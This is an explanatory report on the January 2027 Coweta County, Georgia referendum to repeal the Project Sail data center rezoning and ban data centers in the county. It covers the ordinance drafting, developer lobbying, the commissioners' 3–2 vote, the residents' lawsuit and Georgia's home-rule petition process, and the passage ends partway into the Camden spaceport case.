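# The January 2027 vote on banning data centers in Coweta County, Georgia

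## The vote, the county and the proposed data center campus

On November 23, 2026, Judge Carrie B. Markham of the Probate Court in Coweta County, Georgia, ordered a special election for January 12, 2027. Voters will cast a single yes-or-no vote on both repealing the county commission's April 2026 rezoning of land for Project Sail, a $17 billion data center campus, and prohibiting data centers in every zoning district of the county.

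Residents forced the vote through a petition referendum. Georgia's constitution lets citizens put a county decision to a binding vote if they collect enough signatures, and residents collected more than 11,000 valid ones, which was enough. Hansen reported in *Voters force referendum in effort to stop $17B 'Project Sail' data center* (2026) that this will be the first time any Georgia voters directly decide data center policy. The commissioners have said in a statement that they expect "legal questions and challenges."

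Coweta County lies southwest of Atlanta. It has more than 160,000 residents, about five times as many as in the 1950s, according to *How Data Center Developers Staked Their Claim in Rural Georgia*, an investigation by the climate and energy news site DeSmog. Newnan is the county seat. The Project Sail land is in the rural west, at Sargent, about seven miles northwest of Newnan and some 45 miles from downtown Atlanta. Sargent was once a textile mill village, and houses and farms now line its back roads. Woods cover much of the site, and Wahoo Creek runs through it on the way to the Chattahoochee River. The area also has heavy industry. Georgia Power, the state's main electric utility, has run a power station there, Plant Yates, since the 1950s, and power lines from the plant cross the site.

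### Zoning terms

A zoning code divides a county's land into districts and lists what owners may do in each one. A permitted use is allowed if the project meets the code's standards, while a conditional use also needs specific approval, which officials can refuse. A rezoning moves land from one district to another, changing which uses the code allows there. In April the commissioners rezoned the Project Sail land from Rural Conservation to Industrial. Atlas Development, which applied for the change, could not have gone ahead with the project without it.

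The county's code applies only to unincorporated land (land outside city limits). Cities such as Newnan write their own codes, so the proposed ban would not apply inside them, although the phrase "every zoning district of the county" can suggest otherwise. White-Stevens (2026), in *Will Coweta Outlaw All Data Centers?*, described the ban as reaching all of unincorporated Coweta, including land the county already zones for industry.

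In April 2025 the commissioners rezoned land near the small city of Palmetto for another data center, Project Peach. Palmetto's mayor opposed it, partly out of worry that construction traffic would damage the city's old pipes and streets, but the decision belonged to the county because the land was outside the city.

### Data centers and metro Atlanta

A data center is a building full of servers that store and process data. The *Coweta County Project Sail Data Center FAQ* (2026), by the environmental group Chattahoochee Riverkeeper, lists streaming video, shopping online, using electronic medical charts and asking AI questions among the everyday activities that depend on data centers. A campus puts several of these buildings on one site, where they can share a large supply of electricity.

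AI has raised demand for data center campuses in two ways. Training a model often takes thousands of chips working together, so developers want a lot of power in one place. People using the finished model need quick responses, which favors servers near large populations. The real estate firm CBRE described both kinds of demand in *Fast Growing North American Data Center Market Set Records in 2025*, adding that faster long-distance networks have opened up places developers once thought too remote. Sargent is close enough to Atlanta to suit either purpose. It is unknown which one Project Sail would serve, because officials had named no tenants when the county approved the rezoning.

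Metro Atlanta now leads the country in data center construction, which the industry measures by the electricity the centers can draw. CBRE's *North American Data Center Demand Continues to Outpace Supply* (2026) put the region at nearly 2,900 megawatts under construction in the first half of 2026, ahead of Northern Virginia for the first time. That was nearly 40 percent more than the 2,076 megawatts under construction at the end of 2025. Northern Virginia still has far more completed capacity, with about 4,500 megawatts to Atlanta's 1,800.

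CBRE's ranking mostly counts space that developers lease to other companies and typically leaves out data centers that a technology company builds for itself, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta surpasses Northern Virginia to lead US in data center construction* (2026). Counting sites by state instead of megawatts by metro area gives a different order. Pew Research Center's *Virginia, Texas and Georgia lead the country in planned data centers* used an industry database from February 2026 that listed 94 operating data centers in Georgia and 141 more planned. That put Georgia third for planned sites, behind Virginia with 287 and Texas with 170. The planned sites include both buildings under construction and land that developers are holding for later.

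Atlanta was the country's sixth-largest data center hub before the AI boom. It climbed to second as construction roughly doubled each year from 2022 to 2024, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta's data center rush hits new peak* (2026). CBRE attributes the growth to large commitments of electricity and leasing by "hyperscale" customers, the companies that run the biggest cloud and AI services. The law firm McGuireWoods, in *Georgia Surpasses Northern Virginia in Data Center Leasing*, cites low costs, available land and good fiber-optic networks. State and local tax breaks have also helped.

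Demand looks strong. Only 1.6 percent of Atlanta's leasable data center space was vacant in June 2026, and customers had committed to about 80 percent of the space under construction. CBRE has an interest in both this market and this project. Prologis, the campus's main backer, told DeSmog that Atlas had hired CBRE as a broker. This warrants some caution about CBRE's forecasts, but less about its counts of buildings under construction.

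### How Project Sail changed

The project became public on December 31, 2024, through a Development of Regional Impact (DRI) filing. Georgia requires this review for very large projects so that neighboring governments can learn about them and raise problems early. Under the procedure set by the Georgia Department of Community Affairs, the local government still decides whether to approve the project. The numbers in the filing were the developer's early estimates, and some have since changed substantially.

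| | DRI filing, December 2024 | Version approved, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 13 | 9 |
| Total floor space | 4.9 million sq ft | 4.34 million sq ft |
| Average building | 378,000 sq ft | about 482,000 sq ft |
| Land | about 831 acres | about 829 acres |

The right-hand column shows the current totals, which FOX 5 Atlanta's *Coweta County approves massive 'Project Sail' data center* gave when the commissioners voted. Chattahoochee Riverkeeper had published nearly the same totals two weeks earlier. Four buildings were dropped, but total floor space fell by only about 12 percent because the remaining buildings are more than a quarter larger on average. Buildings and other development would take up about a fifth of the land, and the rest would be buffer and green space, according to The Citizen's *Coweta Commissioners Approve Project Sail Data Center in 3–2 Vote*. At full operation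 the campus would need about 900 megawatts, equal to half of CBRE's mid-2026 inventory for the entire Atlanta market.

The old figures still appear in news coverage. The Atlanta Focal's *Coweta County Voters to Decide $17 Billion Data Center's Fate* (2026), a report on the January election, described thirteen buildings, a number taken from the DRI filing.

The $17 billion figure comes from Atlas, which estimated the value of the completed thirteen-building project at $17,161,900,000. News outlets kept using the round number after the plan shrank to nine buildings, and neither company appears to have replaced it with a comparable estimate for the smaller campus. Reporters have also differed over what the figure measures. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution described it as the finished campus's value, while *$17B Data Center Campus Planned South Of Atlanta*, from the commercial real estate news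 service Bisnow, described it as the project's cost.

An economic analysis commissioned by Prologis assumes $112 billion of investment in buildings and computing equipment over 21 years, more than six times the $17 billion DRI figure. DeSmog could not establish the reason for the difference. Part of it may be that owners replace servers every few years, so a 21-year total would count several generations of equipment, but this is a guess. The $17 billion is best treated as a rough indication of the project's size.

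The schedule is also uncertain. Atlas's DRI filing gave an estimated completion date of December 31, 2036, but that date, too, comes from the older plan. When the commissioners approved the rezoning, officials had not confirmed when construction would start.

### The people and companies involved

Atlas Development, a small company from nearby Carrollton founded in 2017, applied for the rezoning. It specializes in getting land approved for large projects, and its website advertises skill at winning "zoning approvals in difficult municipal and social environments." DeSmog checked two industry databases and found no data center that Atlas had built. Bisnow reported that Atlas owned most of the Project Sail land at the time of the DRI filing and had originally planned residential development there. Atlas's president, Jonathon Ward, has argued that the campus would intrude less on the neighbors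 than hundreds of new houses.

Prologis would build and run the campus. The San Francisco company is the world's largest industrial real estate investment trust, a type of company that owns property and pays most of its income to shareholders. It owns about 1.3 billion square feet of space, mainly warehouses, in 20 countries. It is moving into data centers and wants to add 10 gigawatts within a decade, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *A new group steps in to develop $17B Project Sail data center* (2025). In that article, Prologis confirmed that it was under contract to buy the site. Its executives said Plant Yates attracted them because building next to existing power lines would avoid miles of new ones.

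News reports differ on whether Atlas or Prologis is the developer. In April 2026, FOX 5 Atlanta named Atlas, and The Real Deal's *Prologis wins approval for massive Georgia data center campus* (2026) named Prologis the same week. The reports differ mostly because the companies have roles at different stages, with Atlas handling the approvals and Prologis set to take over the land and construction. Hansen calls Prologis the "intended end user," which could mislead because Prologis is a property company. The businesses that would put their servers in the nine buildings remain unnamed.

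Five elected commissioners govern the county. Al Smith, Jeff Fisher and John Reidelbach voted for the rezoning, and Bob Blackburn and the chairman, Bill McKenzie, voted against it. Smith is a Democrat and the other four are Republicans, so the vote did not split along party lines.

The organized opposition is Citizens for Rural Coweta, which grew out of a meeting on January 6, 2025, at Sargent Baptist Church, next to the site. It has since become a political action committee, a group that can raise and spend money on elections. Its leaders include Steve Swope and Connie Lytten. Before the April vote, opponents collected 7,820 signatures on a petition asking the commissioners to refuse the rezoning. That petition had no legal force and is separate from the one that led to the January election.

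A yes vote in January would ban data centers even on land already zoned for industry, which is more than many of these opponents originally asked for. A number of them told DeSmog that they accept the need for data centers but object to the location. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Coweta votes to turn this 800-acre forest into $17B data center campus* reported that Swope made a similar point to the commissioners in April, saying the project would have had an easier time on land already zoned for industry.

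Supporters have been less visible as a group. Most of the residents who spoke for the project in April work in construction, development or real estate, and they talked about tax revenue and contracts for local companies.

### Timeline

- December 31, 2024: Atlas's plans for Project Sail become public.
- May 6, 2025: The county adopts a moratorium, a temporary halt on data center rezonings and permits, while it writes new rules. Prologis confirms its role later that month.
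- December 16, 2025: The commissioners adopt the county's first data center ordinance, and the moratorium ends.
- April 7, 2026: The commissioners approve the Project Sail rezoning, 3–2. They later impose a second moratorium, this time on new data center proposals, according to BTW Media's *Coweta County halts new data centre proposals*. Swope described that pause as still in effect in The Citizen's *Letter to the Editor* (2026), published on December 7.
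- May 5, 2026: A group of residents sues the county and Atlas in Coweta County Superior Court, the general trial court, and asks a judge to void the rezoning, as The Citizen's *Coweta Residents Sue to Block Project Sail Data Center* (2026) reported.
- October 16, 2026: Citizens file their petition for a countywide vote. Atlas objects a week later.
- November 23, 2026: Judge Markham dismisses the objection, finds the petition valid and orders the January election.

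## How the county came to rezone the land

The commissioners took 15 months to rezone the Project Sail land, and the rezoning passed by one vote. During that time they halted data center applications, wrote the county's first data center rules and held a series of crowded hearings.

### The application and the moratorium

Atlas's rezoning application (REZONE 24-019) became public on December 31, 2024. Its backers had been talking to local officials since October. According to emails DeSmog obtained through public records requests, Leigh Ann Green, a Coweta real estate agent consulting for Atlas, met that month with Georgia Power's economic development staff and the Coweta County Development Authority, the public body that recruits employers to the county. Green met county staff in mid-November and again in early December, when they discussed rezoning the land to Light Industrial, a district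 the county had traditionally used for warehouses, textile mills and gas stations.

Prologis says it joined the project in September 2024. It did not announce this until May 2025, although its logo appeared on a drawing in the application. Its representatives met county staff on February 11, 2025, and that month Green asked the staff to speed up the rezoning because Georgia Power and Prologis wanted it. Companies often keep quiet while they are buying land, but the secrecy meant that for more than four months the residents organizing against the project did not know that a Fortune 500 company was behind it.

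In April 2025 the commissioners voted 3–2 to approve Project Peach, the data center near Palmetto. Hundreds of residents near the Project Sail site then wrote to demand stricter limits. On May 6 the board unanimously adopted a 180-day moratorium. Coweta was the second metro Atlanta government to pause data centers that spring, after Douglas County, according to Metro Atlanta CEO's *$17B Data Center Proposal in Coweta County is Latest to Prompt Moratorium* (2025).

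Project Sail was the main project the moratorium held up. The 180-day moratorium would have expired in early November, but the commissioners were still arguing over the new rules. They extended it, the Atlanta television station WSB-TV reported, and it lasted until they adopted an ordinance on December 16.

### What the drafts and the final ordinance required

County staff released the first public draft in early June, with a requirement for an environmental impact analysis of features including wetlands, floodplains, streams, steep slopes, wildlife and archaeological sites. Commissioners and staff removed that requirement at a work session on July 22. By August the draft also no longer included a requirement for special public hearings or proposals that would have made rural land harder to rezone, according to DeSmog's *Data Center Lobbyists Clear the Way for Mega-Projects in Rural Georgia*.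 Atlas said that the county dropped the environmental analysis to align the ordinance with local, state and federal law, and that the draft still protected residents from noise, light and traffic.

Another provision in the August draft mattered a great deal for the Project Sail site. It allowed data centers on Light Industrial land if the site had "any" border with an area that Coweta's comprehensive plan for 2021 to 2041 marks for industrial employment or as an "Interstate Gateway." Only about 1 percent of the site's 7.5-mile perimeter, or roughly 400 feet, touches an industrial employment area, by DeSmog's measurement. Almost all the rest borders areas marked as rural or as an old mill village. Green had asked county staff on June 3 to confirm that the site touched an industrial employment area.

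McKenzie objected to this rule at the July work session, saying that a small strip of contact with industrial land should not be enough to justify rezoning rural land. The rule stayed in the draft and seems to be in the final ordinance too, because Fisher later defended the Project Sail rezoning by saying that a site has to "abut" an employment center and that this one does.

The commissioners had planned to vote on August 19, but so many people came to object that the commissioners unanimously postponed the vote. They held another hearing at the county fairgrounds on September 11 and kept revising the draft ordinance through the fall. At a hearing on November 18, Mike Lash, a senior vice president at CBRE, called parts of the draft more onerous than similar ordinances in other counties and asked for several changes. He did not mention that CBRE was Atlas's broker. The county then made the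 changes he had asked for, according to DeSmog's *Behind Closed Doors, Georgia County Rewrote Data Center Rules*.

| Subject | Earlier draft | Later draft |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental impact analysis | Required early in the process | Removed in July |
| Building height | 60 feet | 70 feet, including rooftop equipment |
| Road access | No entrances on local "collector" roads | Entrances allowed on collector roads |
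| Electricity | Proof of "adequate capacity" from the utility | Letter of intent showing "preliminary coordination" |
| Buffer | 300 feet | 300 feet |

Lash argued that data centers need little road capacity because they bring little traffic. This argument is more plausible for a finished data center than for one under construction, and Project Sail's construction could last ten years. A state traffic study predicted that the project would raise the average morning rush-hour wait at one intersection from 27 seconds to almost 12 minutes.

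The board adopted the ordinance 4–1 on December 16, in front of more than 150 people, with McKenzie casting the only vote against. Blackburn, who later opposed Project Sail, voted for it. WSB-TV (2025) reported that the ordinance covers noise, land and water use, and building design. The county's community development director said in WSB Radio's *Coweta County approves new data center guidelines after months of debate* that the 300-foot buffer stayed because most commissioners did not want to change it. One resident pointed out that this leaves only the length of a football field between homes and very large buildings.

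WWALS, a south Georgia river conservation group, later posted notes about a draft that included two other requirements (*Notes from Chris M*, 2026). Developers would have to hold public meetings, and data centers would have to use closed-loop cooling, which recirculates the same water. The meeting requirement probably made it into the final version, because DeSmog described the information session that Atlas and Prologis held at Newnan High School on January 28, 2026, as legally mandated.

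Arthur "Skin" Edge IV, a prominent lobbyist and attorney who worked on the Project Sail application, called the county's data center ordinance one of the toughest in Georgia. That may be true, since many counties had none. But several of its provisions were weaker than staff had first proposed, and those changes suited Project Sail.

### Contacts between officials and the developer

Fisher had the closest documented contact with the project's backers. He met Green at a sports bar in February 2025, and on July 29 he met Atlas and Prologis representatives at a law office in Newnan. The emails do not record what they discussed at either meeting. Fisher and the county did not answer DeSmog's questions about the July meeting.

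On June 3, Fisher also sent Project Sail representatives an email titled "FW: Draft 1 Data Center" and invited them to contact him once they had reviewed it. Commissioners were due to discuss the first draft with staff the next day, and the public did not see it until June 6. County spokesperson Cathy Wickey told DeSmog that Fisher appeared to have "emailed the initial draft to external recipients" (*Georgia County Puts Off Key Data Center Vote After Public Backlash*). The email is the strongest evidence that the developer got special access, because the county itself accepted that it was sent.

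Other commissioners heard from the backers too. JC Witt, the Prologis executive in charge of data center investments, met Smith on August 14 and emailed all five commissioners on August 18, the day before the planned vote on the ordinance. Reidelbach arranged to join a data center tour that Green had organized for the same day. Reidelbach had also written to the Georgia Department of Natural Resources, asking it to reprimand an employee who had published a critical analysis of Project Sail's environmental effects. He accused the employee of spreading misinformation. He did not respond to DeSmog's request for comment.

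Opponents say they had less access. Laura Beth, who chairs Citizens for Rural Coweta, said some members spoke to officials by phone when early drafts came out, but the county never met with the group specifically about the ordinance. One commissioner told her that all communication had to go through a group email.

For the July 22 work session, staff compiled 64 written comments on the draft, without names. Smith was puzzled by the list and asked whether the suggestions came from "anonymous people." DeSmog matched the comments to emails and found that developers, their representatives and lobbyists had written most of them. Fisher and Reidelbach had written some. None came from residents asking for tougher rules. A noise consultancy hired by the county did recommend stricter limits, which the county adopted.

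At least six of the comments came from Edge. On July 7, Edge had emailed Fisher, Reidelbach and the county administrator, Michael Fouts, with detailed suggestions on behalf of the "Project Sail team." One was to put off environmental studies until after rezoning. Another 22 comments came from two companies that appeared to be planning a different data center in the county.

Prologis replied that its conversations with the county "followed standard, transparent processes that are open to all stakeholders" and that it had hired no lobbyists in Coweta. Fouts denied that the county had filtered the feedback. He said some residents' comments were in separate notes from a July 15 hearing, and that developers never had "carte blanche" to write the ordinance. He also told the August 19 meeting that staff had never met developers to ask for their input on the draft. Fisher's June email does not contradict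 that statement, because Fisher is an elected commissioner, not a member of staff.

Edge's role is less clear. In August 2025 both Atlas and Prologis told DeSmog that Edge did not represent them, and Witt said in a radio interview that the company was not involved in drafting the ordinance. By December, WSB-TV was identifying Edge as the property owner's attorney, and DeSmog later reported that Atlas had hired him to help with the application. Atlas may have hired Edge after August, but that would not explain the July email.

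The emails are better evidence of developers' access to officials than of their influence over them. Officials saw detailed requests from the industry while they were revising the text, and several of those requests became law. But one company asked for buildings up to 90 feet tall, and the limit ended up at 70. Witt also lobbied McKenzie and Blackburn, who both voted against the project. Residents asked for environmental studies before rezoning and for data centers to stay in existing industrial areas, and they got neither.

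Prologis later hired a former president of the Development Authority, Trae Westmoreland, as its director for data center policy.

### The switch from Light Industrial to Industrial

In January 2026 Atlas revised its application and asked the county to rezone the land as Industrial, a heavier category than the Light Industrial zoning it had first requested.

The new ordinance may explain why. According to the WWALS notes, the draft required a conditional use permit for data centers in Light Industrial districts but not in Industrial ones. If the final version kept that rule, Atlas would have needed a second approval under Light Industrial zoning but not under Industrial zoning. The residents who later sued described the January changes as an "effort to be more compliant" with the ordinance, which fits this explanation, though Atlas has not publicly confirmed it.

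The switch also made the request look worse to neighbors. Jackie Lassetter, who has lived near the site since childhood, told the commissioners that rezoning the land from rural to heavy industrial was one of the biggest land use changes possible.

### The vote on April 7, 2026

Supporters in blue shirts and opponents in red filled the commission chamber on April 7. Eight residents spoke against the rezoning in the time allowed, objecting that the site was too close to homes, churches and an elementary school. Witt presented the project for Atlas and argued that the ordinance already dealt with the residents' concerns.

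McKenzie then moved to deny the application, saying it did not fit the comprehensive plan or meet the county's standards for rezoning. He also said he had visited data centers, read hundreds or possibly thousands of messages and prayed over the decision. Blackburn seconded the motion, but news reports of the meeting do not include his reasons. After the motion failed, Smith moved to approve the rezoning, Fisher seconded, and Reidelbach cast the deciding vote.

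Smith told the meeting that the project was "a no-brainer for the county" and that he would stake his political career on it. Reidelbach called it one of the hardest decisions of his time in office and said he had visited data centers and talked to experts. The Citizen reported that the commissioners who voted yes also cited the existing power lines and the area's industrial history.

Fisher gave a much longer explanation about three months later, in The Citizen's *Why Jeff Fisher Voted for the Project Sail Data Center*. "The number one thing was revenue," he said. He had built a 30-year projection and estimated that the campus could eventually bring in more than $100 million a year for the county and its schools. He wanted that money to pay for roads, public safety and schools without relying on higher taxes or more houses.

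He also thought turning down the data center would not keep the land rural. He said a developer could put hundreds of homes there instead, and he would rather have buildings people could not see than 585 houses. He believed a county spends more on services for houses than it collects from them in taxes, while data centers bring in more than they cost. He suggested the county could use the revenue to buy and protect land elsewhere.

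Fisher's third argument was about property rights. "You cannot use other people's property as your form of serenity," he said. He described a man whose family had held land for more than 30 years and was counting on selling it, as other people count on a retirement account. This may not have been the Project Sail land. Fisher had just been describing a housing dispute in Sharpsburg, another part of the county, and DeSmog identifies the landowner at Project Sail as Atlas, which was founded in 2017. His argument does not depend on the example, but it is less sympathetic when the owner is a developer.

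Fisher said the comprehensive plan did not account for data centers, and FOX 5 Atlanta reported that county planners made the same point before the vote. This is a reasonable argument for updating the plan but a weaker answer to McKenzie, because the plan designated this land "Rural Places," and any industrial campus would depart from that.

Fisher admitted that the location was not ideal and said he had leaned against the project for about six months. Looking at Plant Yates, the rail access and the abandoned textile properties nearby helped change his mind. He had also concluded that opponents would fight data centers "even in the industrial areas," and that waiting for a better site would therefore mean losing the revenue. But in May, Steve Swope of Citizens for Rural Coweta promised that the group would support data centers on industrial land. The January ballot question covers industrial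 land too, which seems closer to what Fisher expected.

The Citizen asked Fisher about the thousands of people who had signed a petition against the project, and he answered, "What happens if all 8,000 of those people are incorrect?" He said his job was to use his judgment and that he would vote the same way again.

### Conditions on the approval

The commissioners attached 17 conditions to the rezoning. They limit the number and size of the buildings and require the developer to:

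- pay for full-sized roundabouts where State Route 16 meets Wagers Mill Road and Henry Bryant Road;
- keep 300-foot buffers;
- protect a private cemetery on the site;
- prepare a decommissioning plan, under which the land would return to its natural state if the campus stopped operating for 12 months in a row.

The buffer condition adds little, because the ordinance already required 300 feet. The decommissioning condition could matter more, since it addresses the risk of the county being left with nine very large empty buildings, but the commissioners left its details for later. Witt said Prologis was open to the idea and wanted more clarity, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Residents had asked in 2025 for financial guarantees to cover decommissioning, but news reports on the conditions do not mention any. Without a guarantee, the county would rely on the owner of a failed campus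 to have the money to clear it.

The developer's obligations on noise are less certain. Hoodline's *Rural Coweta Shaken as County OKs Colossal Project Sail Data Center* (2026), an article written with AI assistance, says that county documents require noise monitoring, limit generator testing at night and call for environmental analyses before the developer can start clearing land. Other news coverage of the vote does not list these requirements, and they may come from the ordinance instead of the 17 conditions. If Hoodline is right about the environmental analyses, they will happen after the rezoning, as Edge had asked.

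### The residents' lawsuit

Nineteen residents brought the May 2026 lawsuit against the county and Atlas. They include Swope and several neighboring landowners, among them Paula and Ronald Bockrath, Harvey Shelnut Jr., and Quillian and Lillian Barber. Their attorney is Robert Abney Fricks. The claims below are allegations, and no court had ruled on them as of the most recent report on the case.

The plaintiffs say the county wrongly approved heavy industry on land that its comprehensive plan designates for "Rural Places and Complete Communities." The rezoning does conflict with the plan, and McKenzie gave that as his reason for voting no. But the plan is a guide that the county uses alongside its zoning code, so the plaintiffs probably need to show that departing from it was unlawful, not just a bad idea.

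Georgia's Development of Regional Impact (DRI) process had examined the project as Atlas first described it. The plaintiffs argue that the switch to Industrial zoning should have triggered a new review. They also say the original filing failed to address as much as 103 acres of wetlands, misstated how much power and water the campus would need, and stated that the site was not in a significant groundwater recharge area (land where rain refills underground water supplies), although state maps show that part of it is. According to the lawsuit, the county maintained that Atlas did not need to file again.

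The project got smaller between the two versions, which makes a second review look less necessary. But the zoning category became heavier, and any errors in the first filing would have carried over into the information that neighboring governments relied on.

**Improper contacts and unequal treatment.** The plaintiffs allege that commissioners communicated improperly with the developers and treated residents differently. They also say the county violated their constitutional right to due process (fair procedures). The emails that DeSmog published are relevant to these claims, especially Fisher's June 3 message, but that message concerned the county's general rules for data centers and came ten months before the vote on this site. A court would have to decide whether it made the later hearing unfair.

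The plaintiffs also warn of falling property values, construction noise, and damage to wells and homes from blasting through bedrock. They want the judge to declare the rezoning void and to prohibit anyone from building or operating the data center on the land. The county, Smith, Fisher and Reidelbach have all declined to comment on the case.

The case was still pending when The Citizen published its interview with Fisher in the summer of 2026. A win for the plaintiffs would cancel the Project Sail rezoning but, unlike a yes vote in January, would not stop data centers elsewhere in the county. The plaintiffs must also prove that the county acted unlawfully, whereas voters can repeal the rezoning simply because they disagree with it.

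### Whether commissioners paid a political price

None of the three commissioners who voted yes, Fisher, Smith and Reidelbach, was on the ballot in 2026. Coweta's commissioners serve staggered four-year terms, and all three won their seats in 2024. Smith ran unopposed that year, according to Branch's *Coweta County Commissioner, District 5*, a page on a voter information site. Branch's *Coweta County Commissioner, District 4* shows that Reidelbach beat a Democratic opponent with 65.9 percent of the vote. Citizens for Rural Coweta's political action committee has promised to campaign against all three, whose seats are next due for election in 2028.

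The two seats up for election belonged to the commissioners who had voted no. McKenzie had no opponent in the Republican primary, according to Branch's *Bill McKenzie*. Blackburn was not a candidate for his District 3 seat. Tim Ryan, an outspoken critic of data centers, ran in the Republican primary for that seat. He had urged the commissioners in December to slow down and write stricter rules.

Ryan came second in the May primary with 31.9 percent of the vote, behind Dakota Hand Caldwell, an accountant, who won 38.4 percent, according to The Citizen's *Coweta County’s Live Election Results* (2026). Caldwell won the June 16 runoff by 2,126 votes to 1,660, or 56 percent to 44, and faced Render Godfrey, a Democrat, in November.

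Ryan's defeat is weak evidence of how the county feels about Project Sail. Fewer than 4,000 people voted in the runoff, all of them in one of five districts. The campaign also involved other issues. The Citizen's *How Coweta Voted* noted that the newspaper had spent months reporting on student complaints and disciplinary records from Ryan's work in schools, and that the state had an open ethics case involving him. The January referendum will be the first chance for voters across the county to judge the rezoning itself.

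## How Georgia voters can force a vote on a county decision

Coweta's petitioners relied on the Home Rule Paragraph, which is Article IX, Section II, Paragraph I of Georgia's constitution. Home rule lets a local government make its own laws on local matters without going to the state legislature each time. Georgia's legislature, the General Assembly, controlled local government almost completely until voters ratified home rule for counties in 1966, according to McMillian (2023) in *Camden County v. Sweatt*, a Georgia Supreme Court opinion that includes the full text of the Home Rule Paragraph in an appendix.

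The 1966 amendment also let voters petition against measures their county had adopted, but the scope of that power was unclear for decades. The Georgia Supreme Court settled much of this in two recent cases, one about a rocket launch site in Camden County and one about house sizes on Sapelo Island. Without those rulings, Coweta would probably not be voting in January.

### What the Home Rule Paragraph requires

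The paragraph gives a county's governing authority, which in Coweta is the five commissioners, power to adopt "clearly reasonable" ordinances, resolutions and regulations about the county's property, affairs and local government. Voters can petition to repeal or amend those measures. They can use the same procedure to change certain local acts, which are state laws written for a single county.

A petition needs signatures from 25 percent of registered voters in a county of up to 5,000 people, 20 percent in a county of 5,001 to 50,000, and 10 percent in a larger county, such as Coweta. The percentage applies to everyone registered at the last general election, whether or not they voted. Just over 60 percent of Coweta's registered voters turned out in 2022, according to *A Referendum Could Settle the Project SAIL Debate*, a July 2026 opinion column in The Citizen. At that turnout, 10 percent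 of registered voters equals about one in six of the people who vote in a midterm.

The petition must also contain the exact language of the amendment or repeal, so organizers must settle the wording before they collect signatures. The paragraph does not give the judge or the commissioners power to revise it later. In Coweta, everyone who signed was asking for a vote on the repeal and the ban together.

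Organizers file the petition with the county's probate judge, whose court mostly deals with wills and estates. Every deadline except the one for public notice then runs from the date of filing:

- The judge has 60 days to decide whether the petition is valid.
- If it is valid, the judge must call the election between 10 and 60 days after filing.
- The vote must take place between 60 and 90 days after filing.
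- The judge must publish a notice summarizing the proposal once a week for the three weeks before the vote, in the newspaper that carries the county's legal notices.

A judge who finds the petition valid must call the election, even if the proposal seems unwise. If the judge finds it invalid, he or she must publish detailed reasons in the same newspaper the following week.

The proposal passes if it wins more than half of the votes cast on it. There is no minimum turnout, and the result takes effect without any action by the commissioners. Georgia allows only one referendum a year on any such amendment or repeal.

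The county pays for the election, and the probate judge certifies the result. In Coweta, the county's Board of Elections will run the voting, The Atlanta Focal reported. The law bars a county from spending public money to sway voters, according to The Current's *Judge rejects Camden's challenge of spaceport referendum* (2022), a report on the Camden County vote.

All of a county's registered voters can take part, including residents of Newnan and other cities that the ban would not cover.

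The paragraph places eight matters outside the home rule powers of both commissioners and petitioners:

1. elected county offices, including their salaries and most of their staff;
2. the makeup, election and pay of the county commission itself;
3. crimes and criminal punishments;
4. forms of taxation that the law does not already authorize;
5. wider regulation of businesses that the Georgia Public Service Commission regulates, beyond what the law already authorizes;
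6. eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use;
7. courts and their staff;
8. public school systems.

Zoning is not on the list, and that omission later helped decide the Sapelo Island case. The paragraph also excludes any subject that the General Assembly has taken over through a general law, which is one that applies statewide. Voters cannot pass an amendment that conflicts with the constitution.

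### How organizers gathered the signatures

The petition drive lasted at least 12 weeks and not much more than six months. The petition challenges a vote that the commissioners took on April 7. It had more than 11,000 signatures by July 23, according to the column in The Citizen, and organizers filed it on October 16. 95.5 WSB's *Special election set for voters to decide* (2026) incorrectly gives the drive's length as "just over a month." The station may have confused the drive with the 38 days between the filing and Judge Markham's order.

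The columnist wrote that nearly 4,000 people waited in line in local parks in the early days, some for hours, and that local businesses later offered space. The columnist signed at a Harley-Davidson dealership, where people were using all four signing tables. Hansen reported that after the judge's order, Citizens for Rural Coweta thanked volunteers who had stood "in parking lots, on sidewalks and at local events" in the summer heat. The columnist favored a referendum, so the account is sympathetic, but the official count later confirmed the support.

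The column said organizers needed about 14,000 signatures, roughly 3,000 more than the legal minimum. They may have wanted extra because some signatures on any petition are duplicates or come from people not registered in the county. That would explain why they kept collecting for nearly three months after passing 11,000.

### Coweta's count and the election date

Judge Markham's order based the signature requirement on 109,703 active voters at the last general election. The petition needed valid signatures equal to 10 percent of that number, or 10,971 after rounding up. By November 20, election officials had reviewed 11,551 signatures and certified 11,065, 94 more than the minimum, White-Stevens reported.

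The margin of 94 signatures could still grow, because officials had not finished their review. Organizers filed more than 14,800 signatures, according to Cedar News' *Data center petition filed with probate court* (2026). Cedar News is an aggregator and a weak source for an exact number. If its figure is about right, officials had yet to check some 3,250 signatures. They had accepted almost 96 percent of the ones they did check, and at that rate the final total would be above 14,000. Even if only one in ten of the remaining signatures were valid, the margin would grow to more than 400.

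The extra signatures could matter if someone challenges the voter total used to set the requirement. The Citizen's *2025 Election Results Across Coweta County* gave 110,656 registered voters for the November 2025 election. Ten percent of that number would require 11,066 signatures, one more than officials had certified. The order also used the number of "active" voters, while the constitution refers to everyone registered, and Georgia keeps some inactive voters on its rolls. The petition would probably still qualify under a moderately larger total, but officials might have to finish counting the signatures to prove it.

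Organizers filed the petition on October 16, so the election had to fall between December 15 and January 14. Markham chose January 12, 88 days after the filing. The judge had 60 days to rule on the petition and took 38, which left 50 days between the ruling and the vote.

The petition was also filed too late for the question to appear on the November 3 midterm ballot, which would have required filing between August 5 and September 4. More people might have voted on the question in November, but filing in August with only a few hundred extra signatures would have been risky.

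Turnout in Coweta was nearly 86 percent in the 2024 presidential election but under 25 percent in November 2025, when 27,182 people voted. If the same number voted in January, the measure would pass with 13,592 yes votes, fewer than the number of signatures organizers reportedly filed. Turnout could be higher, since a well-known local dispute could draw more voters than a city council race.

### The Camden spaceport and the first ruling

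Camden County, on the Georgia coast, began planning a commercial rocket launch site in 2015. Its commissioners approved an option agreement with Union Carbide Corporation that gave the county the right to buy about 4,000 acres for the site. Opposition grew, and on December 14, 2021, residents filed a petition to repeal the resolutions authorizing the agreement.

The county objected in probate court that the petition contained duplicate and inconsistent signatures, and that without them the total fell below the minimum. On February 8, 2022, Probate Judge Robert Sweatt dismissed the objection, finding that no law allowed anyone to file such an objection and that the county had not sworn to its claims as Georgia requires. The same day, he found that enough voters had signed, and he set the election for March 8.

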